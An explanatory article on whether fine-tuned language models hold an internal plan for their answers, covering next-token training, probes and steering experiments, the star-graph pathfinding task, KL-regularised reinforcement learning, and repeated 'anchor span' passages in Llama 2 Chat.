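# Do fine-tuned language models write text under a global plan?

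## What it means for a language model to write under a plan

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. To produce an answer, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, repeating until the answer ends. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes this as a walk through a tree that branches at every token. The procedure has no step for making an outline, but chatbots that work this way write essays whose openings suit their conclusions and computer programs whose first lines set up what the last lines use.

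Where that order comes from is an open question. The network may form a representation of the coming response, or of a strategy for it, before the text shows any trace of either, and this representation may then shape the tokens. Such a representation would be a *global plan*. Alternatively, each token may only fit the text so far, and the order may build up gradually. The question matters in practice because, as Ma and Rui (2026) point out in *Where's the Plan?*, people who test a model by reading its output can't see a plan that exists only inside the network.

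### From next-token predictor to chatbot

Developers first train the network to predict the next token of existing text, much of it from the internet. The result is a *base model*, which continues any text it receives in the style of its training data. Further training turns it into a *fine-tuned model*, which gives useful responses to requests. Instruction tuning also trains the model to predict the next token, but on example requests paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes whole responses and is trained to increase a score learned from people's preferences between responses. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, such as mathematics or code, replaces the human preferences with a program that checks the final answer.

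After any of these, the network still emits one token at a time, but training has changed the probabilities. Shanahan and colleagues remarked that RLHF, though useful for making chatbots safer, can dampen a model's creativity. This raises the further question of whether any strategies that fine-tuned models settle on are conservative, keeping to a few predictable routes that have earned reward, or exploratory, spreading attempts over different routes, some of which fail.

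One technical fact matters for everything that follows. At each token position and in each of its layers, the network computes a *hidden state*, a long vector of numbers, and later positions can draw on the hidden states of earlier ones. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) writes the last step compactly:

next-token probabilities = softmax(W · s + b), with s = f(tokens so far)

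Here, s is the final hidden state at the current position, W and b are learned numbers, and the softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities that sum to one. The function f is deterministic, so the same tokens always give the same hidden state, and randomness enters only when the program draws a token.

### Three meanings of "greedy"

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) argues against the idea that language models rely on what it calls pure improvisation, which one might expect because they learn to predict one word at a time. A model that improvised in this way would be greedy, meaning that it would deal only with the next token. But "greedy" can describe the training objective, the rule for picking tokens, or what the network computes, and a model can be greedy in one of these respects without being greedy in the others.

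Training a base model raises the sum of log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) over all positions t of the training texts. Each term concerns a single token, but the terms for a text add up to the log-probability of the whole text. Next-token training is therefore exact maximum likelihood for whole sequences, as *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) notes. However, the objective ignores how the model's choice of one word would affect its later predictions, because the preceding tokens in each term always come from the training corpus and never from the model, as *Stochastic Dynamics of Generative AI* (2026) points out. If the model gives a bad word high probability, the next prediction still follows the word in the corpus. *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a LessWrong post, describes such training as blind to consequences.

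The program that runs the network chooses each token using the network's probabilities. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) gives the two usual rules, which are to sample from the probabilities or to always take the most likely token (*greedy decoding*). Greedy decoding can miss the most likely text. Suppose that "Yes" has probability 0.4 as an opening and always leads to the same answer, while "Well" has probability 0.6 and leads to ten different answers, all equally likely. Greedy decoding starts with "Well" and produces an answer with probability 0.06, missing the one with probability 0.4. This happens because of the search procedure, so it doesn't show how far ahead the network's computations reach.

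The discussion under *How LLMs are and are not myopic* explains why a model's computations need not serve only the next token. Later positions read the hidden states of earlier ones, so training also adjusts the earlier states to be useful for later predictions. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) distinguish two ways this could happen. In *pre-caching*, the network computes something that doesn't help with the current prediction but helps with later ones. With *breadcrumbs*, the computations that help most with the current token also happen to help with later tokens. To tell the two apart, they trained models with the learning signal from later to earlier positions cut off, and found clear evidence of pre-caching on a synthetic task built for the purpose. A next-token objective can therefore teach a network to prepare for tokens it has not reached, but a synthetic task cannot show how much of this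 happens in ordinary prose.

### Why token-by-token output leaves room for a plan

The chain rule of probability makes the point in general form. For any text y made of tokens y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on,

p(y) = p(y₁) × p(y₂ | y₁) × p(y₃ | y₁, y₂) × … = ∏ₜ p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

*Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, uses this identity to reduce the modelling of whole sequences to left-to-right prediction. The identity holds for every distribution over texts, whatever produced them. A novelist who outlines for a year before writing also has a distribution over books, and one could write that distribution as a product of next-word probabilities. *Thinking into the Future* (2026) stresses that left to right is only one way to split up the distribution. One could equally start with the last token.

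The correct probability of the next token yₜ is the total probability of all texts that begin with y₁, …, yₜ, divided by the total for all texts that begin with y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, so it already depends on what could come later. Suppose "Someone who handles financial records is" has just three possible endings: "an accountant" with probability 0.7, "a bookkeeper" with 0.2 and "a clerk" with 0.1. The correct probability of "an" is then 0.7, solely because of the noun that comes one token later.

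The same holds if a formula scores complete texts for quality and gives better texts more probability. Sampling token by token from the exact next-token probabilities would draw texts according to that global score. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* explains that computing these probabilities requires a sum over all possible continuations, which are far too many to enumerate, so a language model uses learned approximations instead. The chain rule guarantees that suitable next-token probabilities exist but doesn't provide a way to find them. A network could approximate them by representing where the text is heading, or by learning a large number of local patterns.

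### A coherent text with nothing decided beforehand

Coherence doesn't prove that there was a plan either, as a toy model shows. The model stores two essays about how a certain city grew rich. Essay A opens with the word "Rivers" and credits the river trade, while essay B opens with "Railways" and credits the trains. Given the prompt, the model assigns probability ½ to each opening word. After either word, it assigns probability 1 to every further token of the corresponding essay.

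A thousand runs give about five hundred copies of each of the two essays. Every copy is flawless, and its last sentence supports the thesis stated in its first. But nothing selected an essay until the first word was drawn, and that word determined the rest of the text.

Another machine could toss a coin in private, note the result and then write the matching essay. Its output would have exactly the same distribution, so nobody could tell the two machines apart from their essays, however many were sampled. But an ordinary language model cannot be the coin-tossing machine, because it has no private coin. Its hidden state at the end of the prompt depends only on the prompt, so it is identical in all thousand runs.

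Real models also have such junctions, though less clear-cut ones. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) looked for tokens at which choosing one rather than another changes the eventual outcome, and found them in GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, even behind final answers that looked confident. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) gives examples from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model, on school mathematics problems. The study weakened a component of the hidden state that favours common words and compared the model's greedy answers with and without the change. In one problem, the two answers are identical up to "There are 4 friends". The unmodified model continues with a comma and then leaves the birthday host out of the count, while the modified model continues with "invited" and counts correctly. The paper presents these cases only as illustrations.

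The toy model sets an upper limit on what any test of planning can find. Before sampling starts, the hidden state contains only what the prompt already determines about the answer. If a prompt leads to several routes at random, the state can encode the probability of each route but not which one will be sampled. The best possible guess from the hidden state is therefore the most common route, and it is right exactly as often as that route occurs. That is half the time for the two essays, and it would be nine times in ten if the odds were 90 to 10.

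Experiments that predict a response from hidden states usually use many prompts at once, so their success depends on differences between the prompts. Greedy decoding removes the limit that random sampling puts on prediction accuracy, but the prompt then determines the whole text. Anyone can predict that text by running the model, whether or not the model computed any of it early. Once sampling has begun, the text so far reveals which route the response is taking. A probe on the toy model's hidden states would be 100 per cent accurate right after the first word simply by detecting "Rivers".

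Shanahan and colleagues use the game of twenty questions to show that a chatbot may not have chosen an answer in advance. Asked to think of an object, the chatbot answers each question consistently with its earlier answers, and when the player gives up, it names an object that fits them all. If that last reply is regenerated, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that fits just as well, which would be inexplicable if it had picked one at the start. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea with a proof and an experiment. The proof considers two secret words that both fit the game so far, and a player who guesses a letter that only one of them contains. The rules require a different reply for each word. But a chat system that works only from the visible conversation gives each possible reply the same probability in both cases, because the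 conversation is the same, so its probabilities can't be right for both words.

The researchers stopped games midway and split each into branches. In one branch, they asked the model for its secret word. In the others, they named words that fitted the board, one at a time, and asked whether each was the secret. To pass, a model had to confirm the word it had revealed and reject the rest. Standard chat models failed regardless of size.

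The proof does not rule out a global plan, because it assumes that either of two secrets could be the true one behind the same conversation. A model that always arrived at "apple" from the same opening would keep a consistent secret without private memory, because the network could work out "apple" again at every turn. Likewise, the prompt and the text so far must determine any unwritten plan in a language model. If fine-tuning has narrowed the likely responses to a prompt down to one route, the hidden state at the end of the prompt can represent that route, whereas if several routes remain likely, it can represent at most the set of them.

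### Planning, improvisation and written plans

Researchers have recently come to use the same terms for planning, though they define them slightly differently. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) divide planning into two stages. In *forward planning*, the model forms a representation of a goal word at some position before that word appears. In *backward planning*, it uses that representation to produce the words in between. They count planning as successful when the representation helps to cause the goal word and the words in between make that word more likely.

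*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) defines planning causally. Forward planning requires a representation that causes the model to produce a specific later word or concept. Backward planning requires that the same representation also cause the model to produce a context in which that word or concept fits. The paper's example of forward planning without backward planning is the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". The model may well represent "Austin" by the time it reaches "Texas", and removing that representation may stop "Austin" from appearing. But the word "is" would come next whatever the capital was called, so the representation of "Austin" didn't cause it. The discussion below uses this stricter definition.

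The alternative to planning is *improvisation*, in which the network computes each token from the text so far and a later word is settled only when the text reaches it. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) test for this distinction in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*. They look for a component of the hidden state that stands for a future word, subtract it at an early position and let the model continue writing. They count the case as planning only if the subtraction changes the very next token, changes at least one token between there and the future word, and removes the future word from the output. These criteria are usefully clear, because a model can fail them, but they differ from Hanna and Ameisen's. The subtraction can change the words in between even if those words weren't leading toward any particular word. The test would also miss a real plan at any position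 where the next token is the same with or without the plan.

Hanna and Ameisen found a case that meets the strict definition by using prompts like the accountant example about financial records. They tested Qwen-3 models, an openly available family with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters (the learned numbers in a network). The two smallest models always continued with "a", while the largest produced "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that required it. At the word "is", before any article, they found components that represented the coming noun. Setting these components to zero made "an" less likely where the model had got it right, and multiplying them by five made "an" more likely where the model had got it wrong. Neither change had much effect on nouns that take "a", presumably because the model produces "a" by default and doesn't need these components to do so.

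A sceptic could object that the model treats "an accountant" as one long word, so choosing "an" needn't involve planning. Hanna and Ameisen answer with sentences such as "there is 1 dog left", where the number determines the verb before it. It is much harder to believe that the model treats the verb and the number as one long word. Their reply seems right on this point, but the plan reaches across only a single short word, and planning the structure of an essay would require reaching much further.

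All these plans are *implicit*, meaning that they exist in hidden states. Maar and colleagues call a plan *explicit* when the model writes it out. If a model begins by writing that it will credit the railways, its random choice becomes part of the text. Every later hidden state can then depend on that choice, and the ceiling described above no longer applies to it. Models trained to reason at length before they answer produce a lot of such text. Baldelli and colleagues found that this reasoning does not fix models' failures at Hangman, because chat systems commonly delete it between turns.

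### The ladder of evidence

Claims that a model planned its answer rest on evidence of very different strength. It is useful to think of four rungs.

1. **Predictable.** Someone can foretell the coming text, for instance from other answers to the same prompt.
2. **Decodable.** Someone can read a property of the coming text off the hidden states.
3. **Causal.** Changing a hidden state at an early position changes the later word or content in a predictable way.
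4. **Causal for the words in between.** The same change also alters the text on the way, so that it leads up to the new destination.

Only the fourth shows a model writing under a plan in the full sense. Hanna and Ameisen use the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on to explain why the first three are not enough. Its future tokens are entirely predictable, and you could probably decode many of them from its hidden states, but counting in twos requires no plan.

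The standard tool on the second rung is the *probe*, a small classifier trained to recover some property, such as the coming word, from hidden states. A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain the information, but not that the network uses it, since one position may pick up information from another without any later computation using it. In Ma and Rui's tests with rhyming couplets, probes recovered the coming rhyme at the end of the first line, but overwriting the hidden state there had almost no effect in all but one of the models. They call a state that passes only the probe test "planning-compatible" and reserve "causally active" for one that also passes the overwriting test. A flexible probe can also memorise its training examples, so its score means little without a baseline.

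*Steering* reaches the third rung. The researcher adds a chosen vector to a hidden state while the model is writing and watches what changes. Maar and colleagues compute the vector by subtracting one average hidden state from another, for instance the average after questions whose answer is "eye" from the average after questions whose answer is "heart". They add it only at the question mark. The answer shifts towards "heart", and the article before it shifts from "an" to "a", which is evidence for the fourth rung as well. However, the vector may be larger than anything the network produces by itself, and a large enough vector can show what a model could be made to do rather than what it was doing.

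*Activation patching* uses a hidden state from the model itself instead of an artificial vector. The researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies a hidden state from the second run into the same place in the first, and lets the first run continue. If its text shifts towards text that fits the second prompt, the copied state carried information that the model uses. If the text doesn't change, the information may still reach the output by another path, because later positions can attend directly to the prompt's original words.

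Neither method by itself shows what the numbers in a hidden state represent. To find out, researchers train an auxiliary network, either a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder, to re-express the model's activity in terms of many *features*. Only a few features are active at a time, and ideally each responds to a single concept. Lindsey and colleagues used 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Given the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". When they suppressed its Texas features and activated features for California, it answered "Sacramento". Because the auxiliary network reproduces the model only imperfectly, they tested the explanations they drew from it by intervening in the model itself. They estimated that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

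## Why training on whole responses could produce plans

The correct next-token probabilities depend on everything that could follow, so a network that learned them perfectly would take the future into account. But next-token training may not produce such a network. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) describes a simple task on which this training fails, and the reason it fails helps explain what training on whole responses might add.

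### A task that requires looking ahead

The task is to find a path through a star-shaped graph, in which several arms of equal length lead away from a central node. For example, a star might have two arms, 7 → 3 → 9 → 4 and 7 → 5 → 8 → 2. The prompt lists the six links in random order, then gives 7 as the start and 2 as the goal. The correct response is "7, 5, 8, 2". Every graph has new, randomly chosen node numbers, so memorising paths doesn't help.

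Only the 5 is hard to predict. Node 7 links to both 3 and 5, and neither link shows which arm ends at 2. The easiest way to find out is to work backwards from the goal: 8 leads to 2, 5 leads to 8, and 7 leads to 5. A model that works backwards has worked out the whole path before it writes the first step.

Next-token training, however, always supplies the correct preceding tokens, which is known as *teacher forcing*. When the model predicts the 8, the 5 is already in its input, so it only needs to look up the link that starts there. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. Once a model has learned the shortcut, the later tokens don't help it learn to work backwards, so it has to learn that from the 5 alone. This is hard because a single mistake in the chain of backward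 steps leads to an arbitrary node, so a model that has learned most of the method does no better than one that guesses.

The researchers trained models on 200,000 graphs and tested them on new graphs of the same shape. On paths of five nodes, GPT-2 Large, an older pretrained model, was right 48.9 per cent of the time with two arms, 19.4 per cent with five and 10.3 per cent with ten, about what guessing an arm would achieve. A small network trained from scratch and Mamba, a model with a different architecture, did about as badly. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the models nearly always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. Training GPT-2 Large on the first step alone also left it at chance. The shortcut therefore does harm by removing the help that the other tokens could have given in learning the first step.

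Two changes to the training confirmed this. The first was to write the answers backwards, from goal to start, and GPT-2 Large then scored at least 99.6 per cent on every graph. The second, called *teacherless* training, replaced the answer tokens the model could see with dummy tokens, so it had to produce the entire path from the prompt. GPT-2 Large then scored 99.0 per cent on stars with five arms and 97.8 per cent on stars with ten, but it failed completely on stars with twenty arms and on paths of twenty nodes. The models trained from scratch failed on almost every graph.

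The teacherless result is more interesting for planning because, as Bachmann and Nagarajan point out, a model that succeeds must have computed the later nodes and stored them in its hidden states before it outputs the first step. Accuracy on the later nodes also rose earlier in training, which suggests that the model learned to work backwards without being shown how. This is indirect evidence that training on a whole response at once can produce something like a plan for it.

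### How much the failure shows

Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that a model trained on novels would have the same problem. It would learn to write a resolution that fits the preceding conflict and backstory, but not how to choose a conflict and backstory that set up a good resolution. They did not test this, and they say it is unclear whether the failure extends to ordinary text or to much larger models.

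Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, reproduced the failure on graphs with only nine nodes and then removed it with small changes that keep next-token training. One change is to hide or corrupt some of the visible answer tokens at random. If the 5 is hidden, the model can find the 8 only by working back from the 2, which is a shorter version of the problem it must solve to find the 5. The model therefore also trains on easier cases. The method worked less well as the arms grew longer or more numerous, but Frydenlund argues that success on small graphs is enough to refute the claim that standard training cannot teach the task.

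*Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) reports that next-token training again performed poorly on every star graph tested. A model that also learned to predict the order of upcoming tokens reached perfect accuracy on a star with five arms of length five. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) attributes the failure of next-token training to optimisation, since the network can learn the solution when the objective covers several tokens.

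Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025) reach a similar view from theory in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*. They prove that the best possible solution to the next-token objective looks ahead, and suggest that the difficulty is in reaching it. The star task is therefore good evidence that next-token training can miss a solution that requires foresight, but it doesn't show that such training always will.

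### What a reward for the whole response asks of one token

Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026) note in *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning* that reinforcement learning, unlike teacher forcing, exposes the model to its own accumulating errors, but provides only a single number as the reward. The argument below applies to RLHF and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, but not to instruction tuning, which keeps the next-token objective.

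The usual objective is to maximise

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), with y drawn from π

Here π is the model being trained (the *policy*, in reinforcement learning terms), π_ref is the reference model it started from, and r(y) is the reward for response y. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the model's own responses. It measures how far the model has moved from the reference, and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes that movement.

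The penalty matters a great deal. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that without it the best policy gives all its probability to the response with the highest reward, or to several if they tie. This would happen even if the model had explored every possible response and the reward captured human preferences perfectly. With the penalty, the best policy is

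π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. To check this, one can rewrite the objective as J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term is the same for every policy and the divergence is never negative, so J is highest when π equals π*. Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

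This formula gives probabilities for complete responses, whereas the model has to choose tokens. Let s stand for the prompt and the tokens so far, and define the *soft value* of s as

V(s) = β log E[exp(r(y)/β)]

where the average is over the ways in which the reference model could complete s. For a finished response, V is just the reward. Adding up π* over all responses that continue s with the token a, and dividing by the total for s, gives

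π*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) · exp((V(s, a) − V(s)) / β)

So the best policy starts from the reference model's probability for a token and raises it if the token improves the prospects for the rest of the response. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) derives the same relation by treating each token as an action, and Blondel and colleagues derive it from the chain rule.

The value is "soft" because it lies between the average and the highest reward of the possible continuations. When β is very large, V is close to the average, and as β shrinks towards zero, V approaches the highest reward. For β in between, a partial text with a few excellent continuations can have a higher value than one whose continuations are all fairly good.

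The star graph illustrates the formula. Suppose the model gets a reward only at the end, 1 for the correct path and 0 for any other, and the reference model picks one of the two arms at random and follows it without mistakes. The soft value is 1 after the correct first step and 0 after the wrong one. With β = 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of the correct first step by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The later tokens keep their reference probabilities because the first step has already determined the reward.

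But the reward doesn't make the correct step easier to find. It tells the model whether a sampled first step was right. For a star with two arms, next-token training on the first step alone gives the model the same information, and that training failed. The formula describes the best policy but doesn't show whether training will reach it.

### Foresight without a plan

A model trained on whole responses can behave with foresight without representing a plan. For example, a program could look up each token in an enormous table of the best next-token probabilities for every possible text. It would choose openings that lead to good endings, but it would compute nothing about those endings as it wrote.

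Rafailov and colleagues subtitle their paper "Your Language Model is Secretly a Q-Function". A Q-function gives the total future reward to expect after taking a certain action in a certain situation. They prove that each reward function corresponds to exactly one optimal soft Q-function, and conclude that any language model's token scores are the optimal Q-function for some reward. This is useful for designing training methods, but it can't be evidence that a particular model plans, because it holds for any network, including one with random weights.

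Blondel and colleagues explain that, to match the best policy, the network's score for each token must combine the token's immediate merit with the soft value of everything that could follow, which the network must estimate from the preceding text alone. They tested their theory on artificial languages small enough to sum over all continuations exactly, and found that a next-token model and a model that scores whole sequences reached the same minimum loss. For larger problems, they prove that a sufficiently accurate approximation exists, but their bound on the total error grows with the length of the response.

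The size of this task is the best theoretical reason to expect plans. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ texts of just ten tokens, so no network can store the table. It needs a compact way to estimate where a partial text is heading, and it could do this by representing the coming content or a strategy for it. However, simpler methods may be good enough. If answers that begin by restating the question tend to get higher rewards, a network can learn to begin that way without representing anything that comes later. Rewarding whole responses encourages foresight, but only experiments on the network can show whether it has learned to plan.

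### Why a noisy start might favour familiar passages

Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, offer an argument about which strategies tuned models settle on. They had found that models tuned with RLHF repeat long passages, which they call *anchor spans*, across separate answers to the same prompt. To explain why, they start from the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a situation s in terms of the situations that can follow it:

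V(s) = maxₐ { R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) }

R is the immediate reward for action a, P is the probability that the action leads to situation s′, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. If the next situation were random regardless of the agent's action, planning would be pointless. An agent that can freely choose its next situation does at least as well as one whose actions have uncertain results.

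Li and colleagues then compare a model at the start of tuning to an agent in a highly random environment. The continuations of a base model vary widely, so an opening that could lead to an excellent answer may well lead to a poor one. Returning to passages that have already earned high reward is therefore "less risky than exploration", and the model would learn to avoid points from which it can't predict its own continuation. The risk also grows with length. In an illustration by Bachmann and Nagarajan, a model that makes an error on 1 per cent of tokens has a more than 86 per cent chance of making at least one error in 200 tokens.

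The comparison is imperfect because choosing a token has no uncertain result; it simply adds the token to the text. The randomness comes from the model's own later choices, which training can change. The "max" in the equation also assumes that the agent will make the best choice at every later step, so an opening with one excellent continuation gets a high value no matter how rarely the base model produces it.

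Li and colleagues' conclusion requires replacing the maximum with an average over the model's current choices. Early in training, the model's sampled responses reflect this average. The argument is therefore a plausible account of how training proceeds, but it doesn't show that the best policy is cautious.

### A safe opening and a risky one

A small example shows the difference. A response can begin with opening A, which always gets a reward of 1, or opening B, which gets 1.8 if the model continues well and 0 if it continues badly. The reference model picks each opening half the time and continues well after B half the time. Let β = 1.

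| Response | Reward | Probability under the reference model | That probability × exp(reward) | Probability under the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.50 | 1.36 | 0.44 |
| B, continued well | 1.8 | 0.25 | 1.51 | 0.48 |
| B, continued badly | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

The best policy chooses B with probability about 0.56, against 0.44 for the alternative, although B's average reward under the reference model is only 0.9. It can favour B because it is also more likely than the reference model to continue well after B, doing so about 86 per cent of the time.

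Policy-gradient methods, the standard kind of reinforcement learning for language models, make the tokens of a sampled response more likely in proportion to the reward of the whole response, usually after subtracting an average. The average reward at the start is 0.95. A earns 0.05 more than this and B earns 0.05 less on average, so the first step of training makes A more likely. The KL penalty has no effect on this step, because the model has not yet moved away from the reference. Training therefore begins by moving the model toward the safe opening, as we would expect from Li and colleagues' argument.

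The shift towards A may be temporary, because the same first step also makes the good continuation after B more likely. If the opening and the continuation have separate adjustable scores, this second effect is nine times as strong as the push towards A. Once the model continues B well about 56 per cent of the time, B is worth more than A even after the penalty. If the steps are small and follow the exact gradient, the probability of A rises only slightly above one half before it falls, and training ends at the best policy.

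Real training estimates the gradient from a limited number of samples, which can make the retreat from B much worse. In a batch of eight responses, there is a 10 per cent chance that none contains B with the good continuation, so the model has evidence only that A earns 1 and B earns 0. If a few unlucky batches and large steps cut the probability of B to 10 per cent, about two thirds of later batches will lack the good continuation. The model then has far fewer chances to learn it and can keep avoiding B even though B can earn the higher reward.

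Developers also may not train until the model reaches the best policy. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping early, and that such results about the limit of training are only suggestive of what happens in practice. If training stops early, the model may keep a preference that further training would have reversed.

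### What this implies for conservative and exploratory strategies

The objective alone doesn't determine whether a tuned model will be conservative. In the example, lowering β to 0.1 gives B a probability of more than 99.9 per cent under the best policy. Raising β above about 4 makes the best policy favour A, but only slightly, because a penalty that strong keeps both openings close to their original even odds. Korbak and colleagues mention that early work with this objective called it "conservative fine-tuning", meaning that the model stays close to the reference model, not that it keeps to a few routes. If the reference model's answers are varied, staying close to it preserves that variety.

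Under the formula for π*, two responses with the same reward keep the relative odds they had under the reference model. If a program gives every correct solution to a mathematics problem the same reward, the best policy produces those solutions in their original proportions. In later experiments, reinforcement learning often reduces exploration, which must therefore have another cause. The penalty may be weak or absent, the reward may favour one style of answer, or the sampled responses may have missed some of the good solutions. The penalty also limits novelty, because a response with zero probability under the reference model also has zero probability under the best policy.

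Predictable answers alone don't show whether a model explored during training. With β = 0.1, the best policy almost always chooses B and almost always continues it well, so its answers are as uniform as those of a model that settled on the safer option, A.

Either kind of narrowing also makes the response depend less on sampling, so the hidden state at the end of the prompt can contain more of a plan. In the example, the best possible guess at the opening is right 56 per cent of the time at β = 1 and almost always at β = 0.1.

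## Repeated passages in the answers of Llama 2 Chat

Li and colleagues, who proposed that RLHF models write from a plan, found that the same passages recurred in the answers of Llama 2 Chat, a chatbot that Meta released in 2023. The passages appeared word for word and in the same order, with different text in between. The researchers meant their argument about noisy starts to explain this pattern, which they called an "implicit blueprint". They suggested that the passages serve as scaffolding for a long answer. The repetition is well established, but it is weak evidence for a plan.

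### How the researchers found the passages

The study used 80 short prompts from a test set for the chatbot Vicuna. For each prompt, the researchers drew 100 answers from Llama 2 Chat and 100 from its base model, Llama 2, at sizes of 7 billion and 70 billion parameters. They used *nucleus sampling*, which draws each token from only the most likely ones, including just enough of them for their probabilities to add up to a chosen number p. A lower p makes the text less varied.

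Base models vary their text much more than chat models do, so a comparison at equal settings would mostly restate that fact. Li and colleagues therefore looked for values of p at which the two models were about equally varied. They measured variety as the proportion of unique n-grams (runs of n consecutive tokens) in the 100 answers. For the larger models and runs of four tokens, the proportions were:

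| p | Llama 2 70B | Llama 2 70B Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 38% | 32% |
| 0.7 | 49% | 36% |
| 0.8 | 63% | 40% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 44% |
| 1.0 | 94% | 53% |

They settled on 0.7 for the base models and 0.9 for the chat models. These settings match the models' variety only roughly. The larger chat model is a little less varied than its base model (44 per cent against 49), and the smaller one is a little more varied (45 against 40). In the last row of the table, where p = 1 and the program discards nothing, the chat model still repeats itself far more than the base model, so the sampling rule alone doesn't explain the narrowing.

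Even when the two models' answers were equally varied, the chat model reused long runs of tokens much more often. On average, its most common run of ten tokens appeared in about 60 of the 100 answers to a prompt, nearly twice as many as for the base model. About a quarter of the answers shared a run of 25 tokens, roughly a sentence. The chat model's answers must therefore vary mostly between the repeated passages.

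Counting runs of tokens misses passages that differ by a word, and it ignores order. The researchers therefore aligned the 100 answers with MAFFT, a program that biologists use to compare DNA and protein sequences. MAFFT inserts gaps so that similar stretches fall into the same columns, even when some answers leave out or add material.

An anchor span is a passage of at least 30 characters that occurs at the same place in the alignment in at least 20 per cent of the answers. Li and colleagues ranked these passages by how many answers contained them and then by length. They picked up to six for each prompt and updated the counts after each pick so that overlapping passages didn't count twice.

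### One question asked a hundred times

One of the prompts was "What are the main differences between Python and JavaScript programming languages?" Suppose, as an invented example, that one answer opens with "Python and JavaScript are both popular programming languages" and another puts "Sure!" in front of the same sentence. Comparing them character by character would show almost no agreement, because the extra word shifts everything after it. The alignment program puts a gap at the start of the first answer so that the two sentences line up. If at least 20 of the 100 answers have this sentence in the same columns, it becomes a candidate anchor span.

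The researchers drew the result as a Sankey diagram, which shows each anchor span as a block. A band between two blocks represents the answers that contain the first span and later the second, whatever text comes between them. For the Python question, nearly all the chat model's answers shared several long spans in the same order. For a prompt about the gene-editing technique CRISPR, the chat model's diagram looked similar, but the base model's answers had no common anchor span.

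Over all 80 prompts, the chat models' answers overlapped more than the base models' answers from start to finish. The overlap was greatest near the beginning and the end.

### How well the model predicts its own text

Li and colleagues also measured the average probability that the models gave to their most likely next token. For the tuned models, it was nearly 0.9 on text they had written themselves. For base models, it was well below 0.7, both on their own text and on text written by people.

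The tuned models were not this confident on all text. Li and colleagues counted the tokens to which a model gave a probability above one in a hundred million. Compared with base models, tuned models had significantly fewer such tokens on their own text but slightly more on human text. They infer that a tuned model keeps to text in which it can predict its own output, and that this helps it write long, coherent answers.

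To test whether the models "think ahead", the researchers trained linear probes on hidden states from layer 28 of 32 in the 7-billion-parameter models. The probes predicted the token one, two or three places after the next token. They were more accurate for the chat model on its own text than for the base model on its own text.

This comparison changes both the hidden states and the text. Li and colleagues explain the result by saying that the chat model's future text is more predictable. They also swapped the texts, and found that the base model's hidden states predicted the chat model's text better than the chat model's hidden states predicted the base model's text. We would expect this if the chat model's text is easier to predict whichever network the hidden states come from.

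Showing that the chat model plans ahead more would require comparing the two models' hidden states on the same text and checking how well a probe could predict the coming tokens from the last few words alone. Even a clear result would cover only the next three tokens. An anchor span is usually longer than that, so a probe could do well inside a familiar sentence without any information about the next part of the answer.

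### How passages can repeat without a plan

High confidence about each next token is enough to produce long repeated passages. If each token in a passage has a 95 per cent chance of following the tokens before it, a passage of ten tokens will appear in 0.95¹⁰, or 60 per cent, of the answers that reach its starting point, and a passage of 25 tokens in 0.95²⁵, or 28 per cent. Li and colleagues report similar figures, 60 per cent and a quarter. The match is partly luck, since real probabilities vary from token to token, but it shows that local confidence can explain this much repetition.

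Nucleus sampling makes such high chances easy to reach. At p = 0.9, the program keeps only the top token whenever the model gives that token a probability of 0.9 or more. A passage of 25 tokens with a probability of 0.92 each would therefore appear in every answer that reached it, although the model gives the whole passage a probability of only 12 per cent. This makes the chat model's answers look more rigid than its probabilities are, but it can't explain the difference between the models, because the base model had the stricter setting.

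Some repeated passages may have little to do with the prompt. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) found that the phrase "testament to" is common in the output of instruction-tuned models from several companies and rare or absent in that of base models. The paper suggests that such phrases spread when developers train models on text that other models wrote. A stock phrase that appears in answers on any subject isn't evidence about whether a model planned a particular answer, but the rule for picking anchor spans doesn't exclude stock phrases of 30 characters or more.

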